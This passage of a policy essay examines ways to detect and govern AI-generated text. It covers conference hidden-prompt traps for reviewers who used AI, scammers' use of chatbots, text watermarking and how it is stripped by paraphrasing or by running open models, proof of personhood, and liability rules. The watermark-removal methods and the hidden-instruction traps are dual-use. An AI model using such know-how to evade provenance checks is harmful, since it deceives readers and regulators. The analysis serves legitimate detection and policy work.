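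For each paper, ICML drew two phrases from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then read every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under the ban. This is a much stronger guarantee than a detector with a 0.01% false positive rate, which would be expected to flag about one in 10,000 human reviews.

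NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026, apparently with weaker safeguards. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, its phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge", which a human reviewer could easily write. The AI researcher Sara Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. NeurIPS declined to discuss details and may require further evidence before punishing anyone, but a common phrase should never be enough.

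### Objections to the trap

Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate reviewers, and changed his mind only when he found hidden text in another paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the papers.

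Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot without any effort. Auer's objection is weaker at ICML, where the organisers punished only people who had broken an explicit agreement. Organisers could reduce the remaining harm by warning reviewers that papers may contain test instructions, without revealing the phrases.

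The penalty is harder to defend because a paper usually has several authors, and ICML rejected papers for what one of them had done as a reviewer. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer's violation can get every paper they co-author rejected. This gives colleagues a reason to discourage one another from cheating, but a student can lose a year's work over someone else's review.

The ban may also have protected less than its supporters hoped. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to one policy or the other, and Dudík reports almost no difference in scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. But many reviewers under the ban used a model anyway, so this compares two rules, not reviews with and without AI. The ban was also meant to respect authors who didn't want their papers given to a model.

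Critics quoted in Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* warned that the punishments would lead people to hide their AI use. That is a real risk with a detection method that catches careless users. But under the permissive policy, people who wanted a model's help had a legitimate way to get it, which a complete ban does not offer.

### Why a forum can't easily do the same

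Everyone ICML punished had agreed not to use AI at all, so the organisers didn't have to decide how much help was too much. The same phrases in a review under the permissive policy would have proved much less, because those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a model and have it polish their reviews. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, writes that the people overseeing the reviews didn't know which policy applied to each paper. So they couldn't tell from a review's polished style whether the reviewer had broken a rule.

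ICML also knew who its reviewers were and could reject papers they had spent months writing. A home-repair forum could make members agree to a ban on AI text, but losing an account is a much weaker penalty unless the forum checks real names, as Chinese platforms do.

ICML's control over the document mattered just as much, because every reviewer had to work from a file that ICML had prepared. A forum could hide instructions in its questions, but thousands of readers would encounter them, including blind people whose screen readers might read them aloud. The instructions could also disrupt a chatbot's answer to someone who only wanted the thread translated. ICML's approach therefore suits employers, publishers and universities better than open conversation.

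### People who will ignore any rule

Some people who paste AI text into conversations work for criminals. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which workers befriend or court strangers online for weeks before persuading them to make fake investments. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and draft replies, then copied the results into their chats.

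Scammers and honest forum members use chatbots for the same tasks, so the type of AI help doesn't distinguish a scam from a sincere message. Disclosing the AI help would ruin the scam, and people already willing to commit fraud have no reason to fear an extra penalty for hiding it.

Gressel and colleagues also tested how well an AI could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they thought were human, one of which was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% installed a harmless app at its request, compared with 18% at the human's. The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

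Most of the insiders were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, whose managers enforced quotas with threats and violence. A law that punished whoever pasted the text would often punish a victim and leave the organisers unpunished.

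## Text marking, proof of personhood and liability as alternatives

ICML caught reviewers by planting a signal in the papers they read. A chatbot's provider can similarly plant a signal in everything the chatbot writes, and the signal can survive being copied into a forum post. Websites can also check the person behind an account, or set rules about how people use a text rather than where it came from.

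### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, so unlike metadata it survives pasting.

A language model writes one token at a time, after scoring every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which software feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then chooses as usual. The split changes with each token, so "warm" may be green in one sentence and red in the next, and readers don't notice any favourite words.

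Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model or the user's question. Suppose each list holds half the vocabulary, and treat each word as one token for simplicity. Someone who writes without the key will pick green words about half the time, while a marked text might reach 60%. The detector measures how surprising the count is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

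Here T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected by chance. A marked comment of 50 words has about 30 green words instead of the 25 expected by chance. The count typically varies by √12.5, or about 3.5 words, so z is 5/3.5, or about 1.4. A marked text of 400 words has about 240 green words instead of 200, and the count typically varies by 10, so z is 40/10, or 4.0.

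| Length in words | Green words if marked | Green words by chance | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 25 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 200 | 120 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 240 | 200 | 4.0 | 0.003% |

Longer texts score higher because the surplus of green words grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. The formula is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports more false positives in practice than the formula implies. For 50 independent coin flips, the formula gives about an 8% chance of 30 or more heads, but the exact chance is about 10%.

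On a forum with 9,500 human comments of 50 words each, a detector that flagged every comment with at least 30 green words would wrongly flag about 960 of them. It would also miss more than two-fifths of marked comments of that length. With a stricter threshold score of 4, the detector would flag only comments with at least 40 green words and miss over 99% of the marked ones. Even at 400 words, it would miss about half, because marked comments of that length score 4.0 on average. Comments would need to be nearly 800 words long for the detector to catch 95% of the marked ones.

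A provider could strengthen the mark by forbidding red words altogether. This can mark a text of just 16 tokens, but it would sometimes stop the model from finishing a name or a fixed phrase. With the gentler version, predictable text needs more words to carry the mark than varied text does, because the model has fewer real choices to make.

Anthropic watermarks its Claude models' text with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a key replaces the random number normally used to choose between suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The company reports no effect on quality. The watermark works poorly on short passages and on sentences where only one word is correct.

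### Rewriting, translation and open models

A watermark shows how much of the wording came from a model, not where the advice came from. If the Polish installer had Claude translate a reply, the text would carry a full mark. If a member with no experience rewrote Claude's advice in their own words, the text would carry no mark, although the advice came entirely from Claude. Anthropic accepts that a mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

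Proofreading is a less clear case. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the mark can flag text Claude only proofread, which the EU exempts. Anthropic replies that a few corrections may not be enough to register. A short comment to which Claude added two commas therefore probably won't be flagged, but a long essay Claude polished throughout may be.

Rewriting weakens the mark quickly. If a member replaces half the words in the 400-word example with their own, about 220 words will be green and z will fall to 2.0 at most. The loss is usually greater, because changing one word also changes the lists for the words after it. If each list depends on the four preceding words, replacing every fifth word would in theory erase the whole pattern. Light editing ordinarily leaves longer stretches untouched, so Anthropic expects some of the mark to survive it.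 Someone who wants to remove the mark can ask an unmarked model to rephrase the text.

People who want to hide their use of AI can start with an unmarked model. Software adds the mark as it picks each word, so people who run an open model on their own computer can leave that step out. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce the mark, but users can retrain the model to remove it. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of who wrote a text. Marks will mostly identify people who don't know about them or have no reason to hide.

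### Whether outsiders can check the marking

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find out for Claude without having the key. The test asks a model to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words, such as fruit names. If the model is using a key, a given number should shift the choice in the same direction whichever sentence contains it.

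The test detected a known watermark on a small open model but found none in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks. Desyatirikov showed one way this could happen. If the watermarking software treats anything in the user's message as already used, it leaves the copied passage unmarked, and that passage is the text the test checks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this applies to Claude.

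A redesigned test found a shift in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed at the time as unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain numbers, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model showed a shift of the same size.

To check whether a company complies, an authority should therefore ask for the company's detector. It could run the detector on a shuffled mix of the company's new output, other models' output and human writing, and count the mistakes. This would be much cheaper than policing posts, and it would catch a company that marked nothing.

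### What the EU's code asks for text

The EU published its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026. For most files, signatories must use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark. One is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata.

Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The law firm Freshfields reads this as exempting anything shorter, such as a 50-word comment. According to the code, marks may be less reliable in plain text than in very long text. In the example above, about one unmarked text in 430 would score as high as a typical marked text of 200 words. A forum could use such a score as a reason to ask a member a question, but not to ban them.

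Because of these errors, the code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until the technology improves. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its detector is in private preview for organisations of this kind and for some businesses that must check their own output. The homeowner can't use it, and a small forum probably can't either. Restricting access makes it harder for attackers to study the mark and learn to remove or forge it, but readers who can't check the mark learn nothing from it.

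Companies must test their marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate removal, but the code sets no maximum error rate. They must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal showing which detector to use. A checker would then not have to guess which company's model wrote a post.

The European Commission's list of 18 November has 103 signatories to the part for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and xAI are not on it. Article 50 still binds them when they sell AI systems in the EU.

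The code also allows providers to log their chatbots' output and search the log for the words in a suspicious post. This optional measure would suit short comments better than a watermark. Two people rarely write the same 50 words by chance, so an exact match would be strong evidence that the text came from the chatbot, or that someone had asked the chatbot to repeat it. But the code doesn't accept logging as a substitute for marking, and it lets users control what a company logs and for how long. A member who planned to pass off the chatbot's answers as their own could turn the log off. Users who left it on would have to trust the provider with a searchable record of the answers they received, including those about their health, money and relationships.

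### California's law leaves text out

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on 2 August 2026. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its original duties to mark content and provide a detection tool cover only images, video and audio. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that an earlier version would have let people check text too, and LexBlog explains that legislators then removed the word "text" from the duties.

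On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) says the bill extends the act to providers with fewer than a million users. The act probably still doesn't cover text. The examples of edits in the California Assembly's analysis, such as cropping, sharpening and removing background noise, all concern pictures or sound, and TechInformed's August summary of the bill mentions no extension to text.

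From January 2027 the act will also require large platforms to check the content they carry for standard provenance data and show users any they find. This should help with photographs but not with pasted comments. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so it could work well against a company that fails to mark its images. California has no equivalent penalty for a company that fails to mark its chatbot's text.

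### What proof of personhood proves

Checks on the account holder avoid judging the text at all. The main kinds prove quite different things.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passkey | Someone unlocked a device or app holding the account's key | Whether that person runs other accounts |
| Government ID | A document matches a named person | Whether that person still controls the account |
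| World ID | Someone registered with irises not already in the system | Whether that person is the one using it now |
| Personhood credential | An issuer gave someone no more than one credential | Whether they have another from a different issuer |

To get a World ID, a person looks into a device that photographs their irises. Software turns the picture into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already registered, so that nobody can register twice. When the person joins a forum, their phone proves that they are on the register without revealing which entry is theirs. It also gives the forum a different code, unique to that person on that forum. The forum can then recognise a second account from the same person, but it can't match this code with the person's code on another site.

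Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a general version in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or connect the holder's activity across sites, even if the issuer and the sites cooperate. A government could issue such credentials to people who show a passport, without learning where they use the credentials. This would address much of EFF's worry about anonymity, as long as the technology works as promised and people can choose between issuers.

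None of these checks shows who wrote the words. The member who pastes in advice about heat pumps is a real, distinct person and would pass all four. Personhood checks help with this member only indirectly, by letting a forum enforce one account per person. A banned member then can't return under another name, and someone limited to two answers an hour can't post 200 by using 100 accounts.

A market in credentials would weaken this. In 2023 CoinDesk reported a black market in China for World ID registrations completed by people in other countries. If a marketer could rent credentials for $30 each, a hundred accounts would cost $3,000, which would deter a prankster but not a pump manufacturer. Repeated face scans would make lending harder, but they would also be more intrusive for honest users. Criminals who hold trafficked workers in scam compounds could force them to register and to scan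 their faces as often as a site required.

The checks also shut some people out. The World Bank estimates that hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. Others don't own a suitable phone, live far from an iris scanner, or reasonably refuse to hand over a biometric they can never change. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company behind World ID to temporarily stop collecting such data in the country. A forum that required a credential for every post would therefore lose honest members as well as bots. Reddit's policy of checking only suspicious accounts is easier to defend. A home-repair forum could offer a credential as one of several ways to lift the limits on a new account.

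### Rules about conduct

A rule about conduct forbids acts that are harmful whether a person or a model wrote the text. Moderators and courts can then look at what someone did without first determining who or what wrote it.

The simplest such rule makes people responsible for what they post. LessWrong's earlier policy told authors to vouch for everything in AI-assisted posts. The EU's labelling exemption for reviewed text rests on the same principle. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the EU's code calls for publishers to identify publicly who is responsible. Courts can also hold firms responsible for what their bots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal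 in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

On the home-repair forum, this rule would mean that "the chatbot said so" is no excuse for dangerous advice. Moderators could ask a member how they worked out the radiator sizes, and remove the reply if the member couldn't explain. The member could paste that question into the chatbot too, but they would have to do the same for each follow-up, and errors often show up under questioning. Legal liability would go too far here, because many knowledgeable amateurs would stop answering if they had to pay for honest mistakes in free advice. A forum can reserve removal and bans for members who repeatedly post carelessly, and leave fraud and defamation to the courts.

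Posting limits, such as Stack Overflow's 30-minute wait between a new user's first posts, apply to a human relay as much as to a bot. But a single false reply can mislead the homeowner, so limits mainly protect the volunteers who check answers.

Penalties for fraud apply to some of the most harmful posts. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that bans businesses from creating or selling reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It covers both AI-written and human-written reviews and carries fines of more than $50,000 per violation. If an employee of the pump manufacturer posts about two warm winters with a pump they have never owned, the post could count as a false testimonial. Investigators would need to show that the employee worked for the manufacturer and didn't own the pump. Employment and purchase records can prove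 this far better than the style of the post can.

This rule does not cover a hobbyist who invents the same experience for attention. A forum could cover that case with its own ban on false claims of experience. Such a ban would have applied to the invented survivors in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, though their stories would still have been hard to disprove. It would not apply to someone who pastes in sound general advice, who arguably does the least harm.

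Firms that run bots can keep records for an auditor to inspect. The EU's code requires signatories to document how they comply and show the documents to authorities on request. A stronger rule could require bot operators to list every account, record the instructions behind it and keep its messages for six months, as China requires for some chatbot logs. If an auditor drew 300 of these messages at random and all had a proper notice, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the messages lacked one. The auditor could also check an intent disclosure against the bot's real instructions.

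On 9 September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. A register makes audits more trustworthy, but a state would still need to require bot operators to commission them. Even then, an operator that hides its bots from the platform would also hide them from the auditor, unless the platform's account data exposed them.

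### The options compared

The table assumes that the person pasting AI text is acting on their own initiative, unless it says otherwise.

| Option | Breach someone can observe | Who can punish it | Does it reach the human relay? | Cost to privacy and speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | Provider's long texts carry no mark, or a marked post has no label | Regulators for providers, forums for posts | Sometimes, if the text is long and barely edited | Low for privacy, but may expose people who only translate or polish |
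| Provider's output log | Post matches a stored answer | Forum, if the provider helps | Yes, if the log exists and the wording survives | High, because companies store private answers |
| Passkey | Account fails the check | Platform | No | Low |
| Government ID | Document is false or belongs to someone else | Platform, or police for forgery | Only by making bans last | High, because the checker learns the user's name |
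| Personhood credential | One credential opens a second account | Platform | Only by making bans last | Moderate, and excludes people who can't or won't register |
| Responsibility for posts | False or dangerous claim | Forum, or courts in serious cases | Yes | May discourage honest amateurs if penalties are heavy |
| Posting limit | Account posts too often | Platform, automatically | Yes, but only slows them down | Low, though it also slows honest newcomers |
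| Penalty for fake reviews | Invented customer or experience | Consumer regulators | Only when they act for a business | Low, if officials must prove the claim false |
| Records and audits | Missing records or undisclosed bot messages | Regulators | Only when they work for an audited firm | Moderate, because firms keep users' conversations |
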